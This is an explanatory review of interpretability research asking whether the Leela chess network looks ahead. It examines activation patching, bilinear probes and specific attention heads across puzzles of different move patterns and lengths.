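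That makes this experiment more specific to the future move than patching h4 alone. It still does not fully isolate look-ahead, because Jenner and colleagues think these heads probably also have many simpler functions. A rook head could, for instance, help Leela track which lines are open in the current position, and a cut at h4 would disrupt that too. In up to 40% of the puzzles, the same cut reduced the log odds by less than 1.5, even though every puzzle had further moves to consider.

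## What can a probe read about later moves?

Patching the vector on h4 shows that Leela depends on information stored there, but not what that information is. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe (a small classifier) on the network's vectors to test whether those vectors identify the third move. On their filtered puzzles, the probe predicted the third move's target square correctly 92% of the time.

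### A probe modelled on L12H12

The probe has the same form as L12H12, the attention head that often links the first move's target square to the third's. An attention head multiplies the vector on the receiving square by one learned matrix and the vector on the sending square by another. The dot product of the results is a score, and a higher score means more information passes between the squares.

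Write *h*<sub>i</sub><sup>L</sup> for the residual stream vector on square *i* after layer *L*, and *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> for the target squares of the first and third moves. L12H12 works on the vectors that come out of layer 11, so its score for passing information from *t*<sub>3</sub> to *t*<sub>1</sub> is

$$(W_K\,h^{11}_{t_3})\cdot(W_Q\,h^{11}_{t_1})$$

where *W*<sub>Q</sub> is the matrix for the receiving square and *W*<sub>K</sub> the one for the sending square. (Jenner and colleagues' formula has the two matrices the other way round, which doesn't fit their description of the head but makes no difference to the probe.)

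They could have used this score directly to guess *t*<sub>3</sub>. But Leela's training did not optimise the head for that task, so they trained new matrices in the same arrangement:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U\,h^{L}_{y})\cdot(V\,h^{L}_{t_1})+c\big)$$

- *y* is a candidate for the third move's target, and can be any of the 64 squares.
- *U* and *V* are the learned matrices. Each reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 32.
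- *c* is a learned constant. As written, it adds the same amount to every square's score, so it has no effect on the prediction.
- The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

In the knight puzzle, *t*<sub>1</sub> is g6. The probe scores g6 paired with each square on the board, and it is right if h4 gets the highest score. It takes *t*<sub>1</sub> from Leela's output, since Leela's top move is correct in every puzzle in the dataset.

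A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts the moving piece's starting square. It pairs the vector on *t*<sub>3</sub> with the vector on each possible starting square. For h4, the correct starting square is d4. Jenner and colleagues trained this probe with the true *t*<sub>3</sub> but tested it with the predicted one, so when the first probe gets *t*<sub>3</sub> wrong, the second usually gets the starting square wrong too.

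The probe copies only part of L12H12's attention. It leaves out the contribution from smolgen, which depends on the whole board. Jenner and colleagues found that the copied part is enough to read off the third move's target square.

### The scores

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles (about 15,750) and tested it on the other 30% (about 6,750). They reduced the vectors to 32 numbers because Leela's attention heads do the same, but other sizes worked about equally well. *U* and *V* together contain about 49,000 numbers, while the network has 109 million parameters. The researchers repeated the training five times to measure how much the results varied.

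| Method | Accuracy on the third move's target |
|---|---|
| Guessing one of 64 squares at random | 1.6% |
| Probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela | 15 ± 2% |
| Probe on the trained Leela, after layer 12 | 92 ± 1% |

The probe's accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked after layer 12. Cruz later found a sharp drop after the last layer in one set of longer puzzles, probably because the policy and value heads rely more on the immediate move than on future ones. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own set of puzzles that Leela solves and got 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lower on puzzles that Leela fails.

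Jenner and colleagues describe the 92% inconsistently. In the abstract they call it the accuracy for the third move, but in the results section they call it the accuracy for that move's target square alone. If the results section is right, accuracy for the complete move may be lower, since the probe must also predict the starting square.

The probe is much more reliable than L12H12 itself, whose largest attention entry links the right two squares in only 29.8% of puzzles. But the comparison favors the probe, which starts from the first move's square and chooses among 64 squares, while L12H12's correct entry must be the largest of 4,096. Jenner and colleagues also trained the probe for this task.

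A high score doesn't show which of the two squares holds the information. The vector on h4 might mark that square as the place for a follow-up. Or the vector on g6 might contain a code for h4, with the h4 vector contributing only its own location. The probe multiplies the two vectors, so it would work in either case. Accuracy peaks after L12H12 has run, so that head may already have copied information from h4 to g6. The patching results are better evidence that the information is on h4 before layer 12.

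### Why the line has to be forced

No probe can reach 92% accuracy unless the position nearly always determines the third move. Suppose White gives check and Black has two equally good replies. White should answer one with a rook to h4 and the other with a queen to c7. Lichess records only one line for each puzzle. If it is equally likely to record either reply, even someone who understood the position perfectly would predict the correct square only about half the time.

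More generally, the best strategy is to name the square that is correct against the most likely set of replies. If *P*(*r*) is the probability that the recorded line contains reply *r*, and *t*<sub>3</sub>(*r*) is the target of the best follow-up to it, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\max_y \sum_{r\,:\,t_3(r)=y} P(r)$$

| Black's replies | White's best follow-up | Highest possible accuracy |
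|---|---|---|
| One reply | h4 | 100% |
| Two, equally likely | h4 after one, c7 after the other | 50% |
| Two, with probabilities of 80% and 20% | h4 after the first, c7 after the second | 80% |
| Two, equally likely | h4 after both | 100% |

This is why Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the weak model could predict the reply. Their result suggests that the filter worked. The probe was about 92% accurate, and accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, so the average ceiling in their test puzzles must be about 92% or higher. The probe could have missed the other 8% because some replies were still unpredictable, because Leela did not represent the third move in some puzzles, or because of the probe's own limits.

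Without the filter, a low score would be hard to interpret. Suppose a probe scored 50% on positions where Black has two good replies. Leela might represent both follow-ups every time, which would be excellent look-ahead, or it might represent the recorded follow-up in half the positions and nothing useful in the others.

The probe's probabilities could help distinguish these cases. If Leela represented both follow-ups, a well-trained probe should give each of the two squares about 50%. If the representation were often missing, the probe should be confident in some positions and spread its probability over many squares in others. Researchers could also give the probe Black's reply as an extra input, which would remove the ambiguity. Jenner and colleagues excluded these positions instead, so their probe provides no evidence about them. In Cruz's set of seven-move puzzles, the weak model no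 longer has to predict the reply, but Leela must still give it a probability of at least 50%. This allows a second good reply, so low accuracy on these puzzles could have either cause.

A probe can also miss a representation that exists. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models have trained on benchmark questions, describes a failed probe as weak evidence that the information is absent. The failure shows only that this kind of probe could not read the information where researchers looked. For example, Jenner and colleagues' probe reads two squares at a time, so it would miss a third move that Leela represented only on the piece's starting square.

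### What the random network rules out

A good score may be due to the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that accuracy depends both on the information in the vectors and on how much the probe can learn on its own. Jenner and colleagues cite this paper for the bilinear probe (the name for this kind of product of two vectors).

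The problem is potentially severe in chess, because the third move in a forced line follows from the position. A full chess engine used as a probe could find that move from the raw board, and its success would reveal nothing about Leela. Jenner and colleagues' probe is far too simple to calculate variations. The same kind of probe scores only 15% on an untrained, randomly initialized network, which confirms this.

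That 15% is still almost ten times better than random guessing. An untrained network scrambles its input but does not erase it, so its vectors retain some information about where the pieces stand and which squares they could reach. Voita and Titov noted in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) that probes on random language models also did surprisingly well. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measures the gain over random networks of the same design rather than over guessing. For Leela, that gain is 77 percentage points. *Dead Salmons* used 100 random networks, while Jenner and colleagues mention only one, but differences between random networks are very unlikely to explain a gain this large.

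Training made the third move much easier to read from the vectors, but Leela may not represent that move as such. A trained chess network probably computes many facts about the current position that a random one doesn't, such as which squares a rook controls and which lines lead to the enemy king. A probe might combine these facts into a good guess at the third move. If a knight sacrifice on g6 is about to open the h-file, a rook move to that file is a natural follow-up, whether or not Leela represents it. The probe also starts from the correct first move, which narrows the possibilities considerably.

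The puzzle filter partly answers this objection. If it works as Jenner and colleagues describe, a small network cannot easily predict the third moves, even after the first two have been played, but if Cruz's description is right, those moves could be easy. Either way, the probe has an advantage over the weak model because its training puzzles all have a tactical solution, and it can learn what such solutions tend to look like.

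A stricter test would compare the probe with one trained on the weak model's own activations. Researchers could also train a strong classifier on simple facts about the position, such as attacked squares and open lines, and measure how often it predicts the third move. *Excess Separability* requires a similar comparison for its own probes, using the best classifier that researchers can build from surface features. Jenner and colleagues report neither comparison. If a classifier trained on simple facts reached 80%, for example, the probe's 92% would be much weaker evidence of look-ahead than it seems when compared with 15%.

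### The opponent's replies

Probes can also find the opponent's moves, even though patching the target squares of those moves has little effect. Cruz tested this on puzzles labeled 12345, whose five moves land on five different squares. The separate squares matter because in a typical sacrifice the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so a probe could find the reply just by repeating that square.

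In these puzzles, the probes predicted both players' target squares with high accuracy. Accuracy generally peaked around layer 13 and fell for more distant moves, except that the opponent's fourth move was harder to predict than the player's fifth.

This doesn't contradict the patching results, because a probe can detect information that is the same in the original and corrupted positions, while patching can't. In the knight puzzle, the corrupted position has an extra pawn on h6 that prevents the checkmate, but Black can still capture on g6. If Leela represents that reply in the same way in both positions, swapping the vectors doesn't change it, so patching shows no effect even if Leela relies on it.

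Cruz suggests that Leela uses information about the opponent's moves less directly than information about its own. Leela may also not use the information about the opponent's moves at all. Some of the probes' success with the second move probably comes from the input, because the probe on a random network did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones. Cruz suggests this might reflect common patterns in chess openings. A simpler explanation is that the current placement of the pieces limits the next two moves more than later ones.

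The fourth move may be hard to predict for at least two reasons. Cruz suggests that Leela's representation of the opponent's moves may be less direct or more uncertain. The opponent may also have a real choice at the fourth move, because the filter only requires the second move to be predictable. If the same fifth move wins against every reply, a probe can predict it more easily than the fourth. Puzzles in which the opponent has only one legal fourth move would help to decide between these explanations. If the probe still did badly on them, the opponent's choice could not be the reason.

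## Do the results hold outside sacrifices and checkmates?

Most of the results hold, but more weakly. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Averages over the whole dataset therefore mainly describe positions like the knight sacrifice on g6. In the remaining puzzles, the third move's target square still matters to Leela's choice, but the link through attention head L12H12 matters much less, and no other head clearly plays the same role.

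### When the reply lands elsewhere

Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments separately on puzzles where the first two moves share a target square and on puzzles where they don't. Nearly all the effects were much weaker when the target squares differed, but they mostly followed the same pattern, so the third move's square still stood out.

The difference in scale between the two groups' charts is most visible when whole attention heads are patched. Judging by the color scales, the largest average effect of any head is at least 0.4 in the shared-target group and below 0.2 in the other. A fall of 0.4 in log odds lowers a 50% probability to 40%, and a fall of 0.2 lowers it to 45%.

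Patching the third move's square lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average across the whole dataset, but the effect in the smaller group is hard to infer from this average. The reduction could be 2.0 in the shared-target puzzles and 1.3 in the others, or 2.2 and 0.3. The probe's 92% accuracy is more informative because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Even if the probe were right on every shared-target puzzle, it would need about 53% accuracy on the others to reach 92% overall. That is far more than the 15% that a probe on a random network achieves across the whole dataset, so the probe's success isn't confined to sacrifices.

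L12H12 is the exception to the general pattern. On the full dataset, zeroing the link from the third move's target to the first move's has a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together, but in the puzzles with different targets it has a smaller effect. Zeroing those other entries is also the only ablation in the study that has a larger effect in these puzzles than on the full dataset. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function in these positions, though a less important one, since patching the whole head has much less effect there. The reversal doesn't prove that the link is unused, because the comparison is between one entry and 4,095.

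The contrast may also be partly due to how L12H12 was chosen: it had the largest average effect over a dataset of mostly shared-target puzzles. A head that mattered only in the other 17% would have been unlikely to stand out in that average. To find such a head, researchers have to analyze each kind of puzzle separately, as Cruz later did.

### A notation for target squares

Cruz labels each puzzle by the pattern of its target squares. The first move's target gets the digit 1. A later move to a square that has already appeared repeats that square's digit, and a move to a new square gets the next unused digit. Four patterns matter for three-move lines:

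- 112: White's knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it there, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.
- 123: White's queen gives check on h7, with a knight on g5 protecting it. Black's king steps to f8, its only free square, and the queen gives checkmate on h8.
- 122: White's rook gives check on e8, and Black's knight blocks on f8. The rook captures the knight with checkmate, because a bishop protects it there.
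- 111: White has two rooks on the e-file. One gives check on e8, a black rook captures it, and the other recaptures with checkmate.

The 112 line is the puzzle from the 2024 paper, while the other three are standard mating patterns. The remaining possibility, 121, almost never occurs. If the opponent's reply lands elsewhere, the player's piece is still on the first square, so the player cannot move another piece there. The only exception is an en passant capture, because the capturing pawn lands on a different square from the pawn it removes.

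The 2024 split therefore compares puzzles that begin 112 or 111 with puzzles that begin 122 or 123. Cruz's three-move sets are narrower because they contain only puzzles whose solution ends after the third move. The prefix M marks puzzles that end in checkmate, and N marks those that don't. An N112 puzzle, for example, could be a sacrifice that wins back more material than it gave up. Cruz analyzed only sets with more than 50 puzzles.

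### Different patterns, different heads

| Set | Example targets | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads that respond most to patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | g6, g6, h4 | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | h7, f8, h8 | Intermediate | None strongly |
| 122 | e8, f8, f8 | Weakest | None strongly |
| 111 | e8, e8, e8 | Not comparable | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching the shared square in 122 has a smaller effect than patching in 123. This is surprising at first, because the reply and the follow-up both target that square, so patching it can disturb information about both moves. The strong result for 112 therefore doesn't come simply from two moves sharing a square, but also depends on which two moves share it.

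L12H12 has the largest effect of any head in any three-move set, at 0.73 in the 112 set. An effect of that size would lower a probability from 50% to 33%. In the shared-target group of the 2024 study, the largest effect was probably between 0.4 and 0.6. That group also included 111 puzzles and longer lines, which would lower the measured effect of a head that matters mainly in short 112 lines.

In 111, the third move's target is also the first move's target, which is important late in the network in every puzzle. Patching that square can't isolate the third move, so Cruz leaves 111 out of the ordering. Sandmann and colleagues, who say they follow the 2024 procedure, also exclude puzzles in which a later move returns to the first move's square, and puzzles in which the altered square is a target in the solution. These two rules leave 12,080 of the 20,670 solved puzzles for which they found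 a suitable corrupted position. If the 2024 averages for patching squares rest on a similar selection, they provide almost no evidence about 111.

L12H12 also has no information to move between two different squares in these lines, so it makes sense that other heads matter more. It is unclear what L11H10 and L11H13 do. Cruz cut individual links in both heads on the five-move puzzles that seemed to respond most to patching them, and found that the heads played only a minor role in moving information between the squares of the line. They may do something other than look-ahead, such as counting the pieces each side has aimed at e8. That count largely determines whether a series of captures on e8 works, and a network could get it from the current position. Nobody has tested whether these heads do this.

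### Lines that end in checkmate

Checkmate changes the results even within the 112 set. When Cruz divided that set, the link from the third move's target to the first move's target through L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate than in the others. L12H12 also mattered more in five-move puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in five-move puzzles that did not.

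Cruz concludes that Leela may use different mechanisms for mating and non-mating positions, with L12H12 more active in mating positions and L12H17 more active in non-mating ones. For three-move puzzles, only the claim about L12H12 has support, because patching L12H17 has no significant effect. L12H17 therefore can't be what replaces L12H12 in a short line that wins a piece. It is unclear what carries the information in those puzzles, just as it is in 123.

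The two groups of puzzles also differ in ways other than checkmate itself. Queens and rooks deliver many of the mates, and the third move's square is often close to the enemy king. Checkmate also ends the game, while the value of winning a knight depends on later play. L12H12 could be responding to any of these differences. Cruz does not report matching the two groups for the piece that makes the third move, or for how confident Leela was before the intervention. Comparing only puzzles in which a rook makes the third move, for example, would remove one of these differences.

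The player has only one winning move at each turn, except in a few mating puzzles. Cruz found 10 puzzles of the 112 type in which the same sacrifice and capture allow either of two checkmates. In the one where L12H12 contributed most, both mates supported the sacrifice, but the head's contribution was fairly small. Ten puzzles are too few to establish how Leela generally combines two follow-ups.

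### Why one head stands out only in 112

Jenner and colleagues suggested that some of the components they found might specialize in sacrifices. L12H12 has its largest effect in the pattern where the opponent usually captures a sacrificed piece, which is consistent with this suggestion. But the results would look much the same if the head specialized in the geometry of 112 lines, regardless of material.

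In a 112 line, the opponent captures the piece that made the first move, so a different piece has to make the third. The two targets need not be one move apart for that piece. For example, a rook can't go from h4 to g6 in one move. In the 123 and 122 examples, the first piece survives and also makes the third move, so its two targets must be one move apart, like h7 and h8 for a queen or e8 and f8 for a rook. Leela's rook and bishop heads might carry information from h8 back to h7 without L12H12, and if many of them did this together, patching one at a time would show little effect.

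This explanation is untested. The 2024 experiment on piece-movement heads can't test it, because Jenner and colleagues left intact the link from the third move's target to the square the piece would come from. When the same piece makes the first and third moves, that square is the first move's target, so this is the link the explanation concerns. Leaving it intact could also partly explain why the experiment had smaller effects in puzzles with different targets. Researchers could begin by dividing the 123 puzzles by whether one piece makes both moves, then repeat the experiment with that link cut as well.

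There are other reasons to think that several heads are involved. In 123, the third move's square matters for the output, and information on that square can only reach the first move's squares through attention. If no single head has a strong effect, several probably contribute. One head can also compensate for another, as Sandmann and colleagues found in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Among cases where the correct move was still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, cutting L12H12's link removed it from first place in 29.9%, and cutting the corresponding link in L13H3 as well raised this to 44.4%. Patching one head at a time would therefore underestimate the effects of both heads.

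A third possibility is that each 123 puzzle relies on one head, but the head differs between puzzles. The set includes any line with three separate targets, and Leela may not process all of these lines the same way. Averaging each head's effect over the set can't distinguish this from several heads contributing in every puzzle. A better test would be to take the largest effect of any head in each puzzle and average those values over the set. That average would be larger if each puzzle relied on one head than if several heads contributed.

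Leela may also look ahead less in these positions. The weaker effects of the third move's square in 123 and 122 are consistent with that, but they have another possible cause. Without information about the rook's move to h4, the knight move to g6 would just lose a knight. The check on h7 loses no material, so Leela might still rate it highly without information about the queen's move to h8. The same loss of information could therefore lower Leela's rating of a sacrifice more than its rating of a safe check, even if Leela looks ahead equally in both cases.

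The probes succeed on five-move puzzles with five different target squares, so information about later moves is not confined to lines that begin with a capture on the first move's square. This does not show how much Leela relies on that information. The evidence for look-ahead is weaker in 122 puzzles, where the third move's square has little effect and no head stands out. A probe that predicts the right square might be detecting the opponent's reply, which lands on the same square. These results are compatible with little or no look-ahead, or with look-ahead that these methods fail to detect.

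Average effects also don't show whether Leela looks ahead in a smaller share of 123 puzzles than of 112 puzzles, or in the same share but with less influence on its choice. A test from Sandmann and colleagues could help. They count look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square lowers the log odds by more than the 95th percentile of the drops from patching random squares in the same way. Applying this test separately to the solved puzzles in each set would give the proportion with look-ahead for each pattern, though it could miss look-ahead that has little effect on the output.

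None of these comparisons isolates sacrifices. A 112 line can begin with an even trade, and a 123 line can include a sacrifice, since the player may leave a queen under attack and let the opponent take it on another square. Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as involving a sacrifice if the player's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line. This definition doesn't depend on target squares, so researchers could use it to compare sacrifices with other lines within both 112 and 123. If L12H12 specializes in sacrifices, it should matter more when the player gives up material, whichever squares the moves share. If it specializes in the 112 pattern, it should also matter in 112 lines that begin with an even trade, and much less when the opponent captures the sacrificed piece on another square.

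## What happens with longer lines and with two good first moves?

In the 112 pattern, the opponent captures on the first move's square and the player then moves somewhere else. The same pattern can occur later in a line, and Cruz used longer puzzles to test whether Leela handles it the same way there. In a separate experiment, Cruz looked at puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves similar probabilities. Each experiment needed its own selection of puzzles, with these thresholds according to Cruz:

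| | Three and five moves | Seven moves | Two first moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's probability for the correct first move | Below 5% | Up to 20% | Below 5% |
| Weak model's probability for the reply | Above 70% | No condition | Above 70% |
| Leela's probability for the first move | At least 50% | At least 50% | At least 30% for each |
| Leela's probability for the second and third moves | At least 50% | At least 50% | At least 70% in each line |
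| Puzzles | About 22,500 | About 2,200 | About 600 |

The five-move puzzles come from the 2024 dataset, so they passed the same filter as the three-move puzzles. The other two sets are new, and Cruz drew both from the full Lichess database of about 4 million puzzles.

### The fifth move

In a five-move line, the player moves three times. Patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect on the first move in the set 11223, a moderate effect in 11234 and a weak one in 11233. These lines all begin with a reply on the first move's square, and they differ in how they end:

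- 11223: the opponent's fourth move lands where the player has just moved, often as a second capture, and the fifth move lands on a new square.
- 11234: the fourth and fifth moves land on two new squares.
- 11233: the fifth move lands where the fourth has just landed, as when a piece blocks a check and the player captures it.

Cruz found the same order for the third move, where 112 had the largest effect, then 123, then 122. Cruz therefore uses letters to label the target squares of any three successive moves that start with the player's. AAC stands for lines like 112 wherever they occur, ABC for lines like 123, and ACC for lines like 122.

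Under the proposed rule, which uses the same letters, attention head L12H12 moves information from C back to A, or to the first move's square, when the line contains AAC. It does so less for ABC and not at all for ACC. If a line matches at two points, the later match often takes precedence. In 11223, the first three moves and the last three both have the form AAC, so the rule predicts that L12H12 will mainly carry information from the fifth move's square.

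Cruz tested this by cutting single links in the head:

| Set | Last three moves | Links through L12H12 that matter |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | AAC | Fifth to first, fifth to third |
| 11234 | ABC | Fifth to first (less strongly), third to first |
| 11233 | ACC | Third to first |
| 12334 | AAC | Third to first |
| 12344 | ACC | None of these |

The first three rows fit this explanation. In 11223, the link from the third move to the first is also weaker than in any other set that begins 112, as expected if the later match takes over.

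The last two rows are exceptions, and Cruz acknowledges both. A line of the form 12334 ends in AAC, so L12H12 should mainly read the fifth move's square, but it reads the third's. In 12344, it should carry some information from the third move because the line begins ABC, but it doesn't. Yet patching the fifth move's square has a larger effect in 12334 than in 12345 or 12344, as the pattern predicts. The information on that square apparently matters in 12334 but reaches the first move by some route other than this link. The results for the squares therefore support the ordering of the patterns better than the results for the head do.

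The rule could also fit many different results, because it allows two destinations for the information and doesn't specify when the earlier match wins, only that it "often takes precedence". Cruz lists 11112 as another case in which information goes directly from the fifth move to the first, but the first and third moves in 11112 share a target square, so the experiment can't distinguish a link to the first move from a link to the third. The clean evidence that L12H12 reads two of the player's turns past the first comes from 11223 and, more weakly, 11234.

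Still, the rule makes one earlier result more informative. In 11223, L12H12 seems to respond to a sacrifice that is still two moves away, which would be unexpected if it had learned only that a sacrifice on the current turn tends to prepare a move elsewhere.

### Two other heads

L12H17 has no significant effect in three-move puzzles but matters in several five-move sets. When Cruz cut its links one by one, almost the whole effect came from the link between the third move's target and the first's. So this head does what L12H12 does in short lines, but only when the line continues past the third move. L12H17 may still carry information about the fifth move, if an earlier head has already copied it to the third move's square. One could test this by patching the fifth move's square at an early layer and measuring what L12H17 sends.

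Cruz's description of when L12H17 is active doesn't quite fit all of Cruz's examples. Cruz says the head responds to lines whose first two moves go to the same square and whose last two go to different squares, preferably with the fifth move returning to the first move's square. In 11231, which fits this description, Leela relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. But Cruz also names 11222 and 12223 as sets that respond strongly to patching L12H17 and hardly at all to patching L12H12, although 11222 ends with two moves to the same square and 12223 begins with moves to two different squares.

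L13H3 contributes less than either. It links the same two squares in 11223 and 11233, where L12H12 is also active. This is consistent with the backup role that Sandmann and colleagues found for L13H3. No head stands out in 12233 and 12234, as in the short 122 lines.

Leela has 360 heads, and some of the puzzle sets contain little more than 50 puzzles, so a few heads will look important in a few sets by chance. Cruz responds that the analysis covered every five-move set with at least 50 puzzles and that sets with the same pattern behave alike. This is a good answer for L12H12, whose link from the third move to the first appears in every set that begins 112, but a weaker one for L12H17 and L13H3, because Cruz seems to have found their patterns in the same few sets that support them.

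### Seven-move lines

For the longest lines, Cruz kept puzzles whose solution was exactly seven moves long, four of them the player's. The seventh move also had to land on a different square from the player's earlier moves, since otherwise patching could not separate its effect from theirs. Only about one Lichess puzzle in 1,800 passed, even with the looser limits on the weak model.

Patching the seventh move's square has a small but measurable effect in most of the sets, though its size varies considerably. Cruz calls the effect in 1123456 non-negligible but relatively small, and suggests that seven moves is probably the limit of Leela's look-ahead. A probe for the seventh move's square in the same set did only slightly better on Leela than on a randomly initialised network. L12H12 passes a little information from the seventh move to the first in 1123334, 1111234 and 1123456, but in most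 other sets it mainly draws on the third and fifth moves. In 1112345 and 1234567, it connects squares that Cruz could not match to any move in the line.

The ordering of patterns also holds only partly here. Among lines that begin 1123, those ending in ACC still have the smallest seventh-move effect, but those ending in ABC and AAC have about equal effects.

Cruz sums this up in the abstract by saying that the model can process information about positions "up to seven moves ahead", and the phrase remains in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. This is correct in the sense that changing what is stored on the seventh move's square changes the first move's probability in some puzzles. But a small effect in selected puzzles doesn't show that the model can reliably work out lines of this length. The seventh move is also only the player's fourth, and Jenner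 and colleagues would count it as six turns ahead, since their abstract describes the third move as "2 turns ahead". Cruz is more careful in the conclusion, and adds that the ability weakens steadily as moves become more distant.

That steady weakening is itself hard to interpret, because several things besides Leela's limits would produce it:

- **Easier puzzles.** With the looser limit on the weak model, more of these puzzles may yield to simple rules of thumb, and Leela's choice would then depend less on any later move.
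- **More choice for the opponent.** The condition on the reply is looser, and nothing in the filter makes the fourth or sixth move predictable. The ceiling on a probe's accuracy therefore falls with each turn. If the opponent follows the recorded line 80% of the time at each turn, and any departure changes where the player should move next, the ceiling is 80% for the third move's square, 64% for the fifth's and 51% for the seventh's.
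- **No check on the end of the line.** Leela has to find the first three moves, but not the fifth or seventh. In some puzzles it may not find the seventh move even when it reaches that position, so it may have represented a different one from the start.
- **The corrupted positions.** Each altered position only has to make the first move bad. Many alterations will do this by spoiling the third or fifth move, and they may leave the information on the seventh move's square unchanged, so patching it would have no effect.

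The first two of these make comparisons between the datasets unreliable. If the fifth move matters more in the 2024 puzzles than the seventh does in the new ones, the filter could be part of the reason. Comparing the third, fifth and seventh moves within the same seven-move puzzles avoids that problem. The effects decline there too, but the opponent's choices and the corrupted positions still favour the earlier moves.

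So these results don't show that seven moves is either a limit or a dependable range. To make the test fairer, researchers could apply the looser filter to three-move puzzles and measure how much the filter alone lowers the effects. They could also choose alterations that leave the line intact until the last move, such as an extra pawn that only blocks the final check.

### Two candidate first moves

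In the 2024 dataset, the correct first move usually has no serious alternative. For the two-line experiment, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves at least 30% each and is then confident about how both lines continue. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, which had to be three moves long and not end in checkmate. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, and the third move in each line had to land on a different square from the reply. The corrupted position had to make Leela unlikely to play either first move.

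About one Lichess puzzle in 6,800 met all these conditions. Cruz plots four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, 267 in total. Two of these groups are smaller than the minimum of 50 that Cruz set for puzzle sets elsewhere.

Lichess puzzles have only one good first move, although Cruz introduces these as positions with two equally good moves. One of Leela's two candidates is therefore correct, and the other is a mistake that it rates about as highly. The experiment relaxes the condition that Leela rates one move well above the others, but it does not test positions where either of two moves would be good.

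Cruz labels each group by the target squares of the correct line and its rival, starting with the line Leela gives the higher probability. In the group 123425, for instance, the moves of one line land on squares 1, 2 and 3, and those of the other on 4, 2 and 5, so the lines share only the target square of the opponent's reply. This could happen if the king has only one escape square, whichever way the player gives check.

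Patching the target square of line B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to play line A's first move, and vice versa. This is expected because the policy head scores a move partly from its target square. Patching that square lowers the move's score, and because move probabilities sum to one, other moves become more likely.

Patching the *third* move's square in line B often raised the odds of the first move in line A, and vice versa. Something about the follow-up in B was supporting B's first move, and when Cruz removed it, Leela shifted towards A. General damage to the network would tend to make a correct move less likely, but this intervention made one more likely by disturbing a square that the move's own line doesn't use.

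The increase could occur even if Leela evaluates each line separately and compares them only when it turns the moves' scores into probabilities. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 45%, and all other moves share 5%. If patching lowers only B's score, by 1, A's probability rises to about 70%. Its log odds rise by 0.84, although its score has not changed.

Cruz's work on L12H12 suggests that this is roughly what happens. The head moved information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant links between the two lines. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from BT4, a larger Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they broke down the network's computations into simpler features and traced which of them affected the probability of each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely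 in parallel, which they link to the design of the policy head. These pathways are for candidate first moves, though, and need not involve any later move.

Whether evaluating lines separately and then choosing one counts as search is partly a matter of definition. A program that worked out two lines, scored each and played the better one would be searching, if only a little. We can't yet say that Leela does this, because Cruz reports averages over groups of puzzles. Leela might follow only line A in half the puzzles and only line B in the other half. Patching A's third move would then have an effect in the first half and patching B's in the second, and the averages would show both effects even though Leela never followed two lines in the same position. Counting the puzzles in which *both* patches have a clear effect would settle this, and the existing data should be enough.

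The third move's square may also matter for a more mundane reason: the move may already be legal, and Leela may be considering it as a first move. Sandmann and colleagues give an example from a puzzle that Leela solves. Black plays a knight to g3, a pawn captures it, and a rook goes to h6 with checkmate. When they read off the move probabilities that each layer would produce, the rook move led after layer 12 with 51.7%, ahead of the knight move's 28.0%. In the final output, the knight move had 87.5% and the rook move almost nothing. Patching h6 in such a position could disturb the rook move as a candidate for the current turn as well as the later mate.

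This probably explains only a small part of Cruz's result. If an immediate move to B's third square has a probability of 5% in the final output, removing it would raise the log odds of a 50% move by only about 0.1. But the effects in this experiment are smaller than those with a single line. Cruz attributes the smaller effects mostly to the probability being split between two moves, and notes that the split is noticeably uneven in half to two thirds of the puzzles. Restricting the analysis to puzzles where neither third move can be played immediately would remove the doubt.

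The experiment is decent evidence that Leela doesn't always follow just one promising line, since information about how a competing line continues can also affect its output. It isn't evidence that Leela considers several replies by the opponent, because Cruz kept only lines in which Leela gives the opponent's reply a probability of at least 70%. A human player choosing between two candidate moves usually spends most of the effort on the opponent's possible replies.

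### Positions with two mates

Cruz studied checkmates separately from the two-line experiment because L12H12 seems to treat them differently. Cruz tried to find 112 puzzles in which two different first moves both force mate on the third move, but none of the 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

Cruz suggests that such positions may be extremely rare and that Leela's training may never have included one. Their absence is more likely due to the Lichess rules, which exclude any position with two winning first moves, however often it occurs in games. Running a chess engine over ordinary games would show how common these positions are and provide natural examples to study.

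Cruz instead composed some positions by hand. In one simple example, Leela preferred rook moves to either of the two mating lines. L12H12 still attended mainly to the target squares of those lines, but weakly. Cruz then changed the position to make the rook moves less attractive. Leela now favoured the mating lines, and L12H12 attended to their squares much more strongly.

In both lines, the head connected the third move's square to the first move's square, from g8 to f7 and from c8 to d7. It also connected each line's third move to the other line's first move, which it had not done to any significant extent in the non-mating puzzles. Cruz takes these cross-line links as a sign that Leela evaluates several winning lines together.

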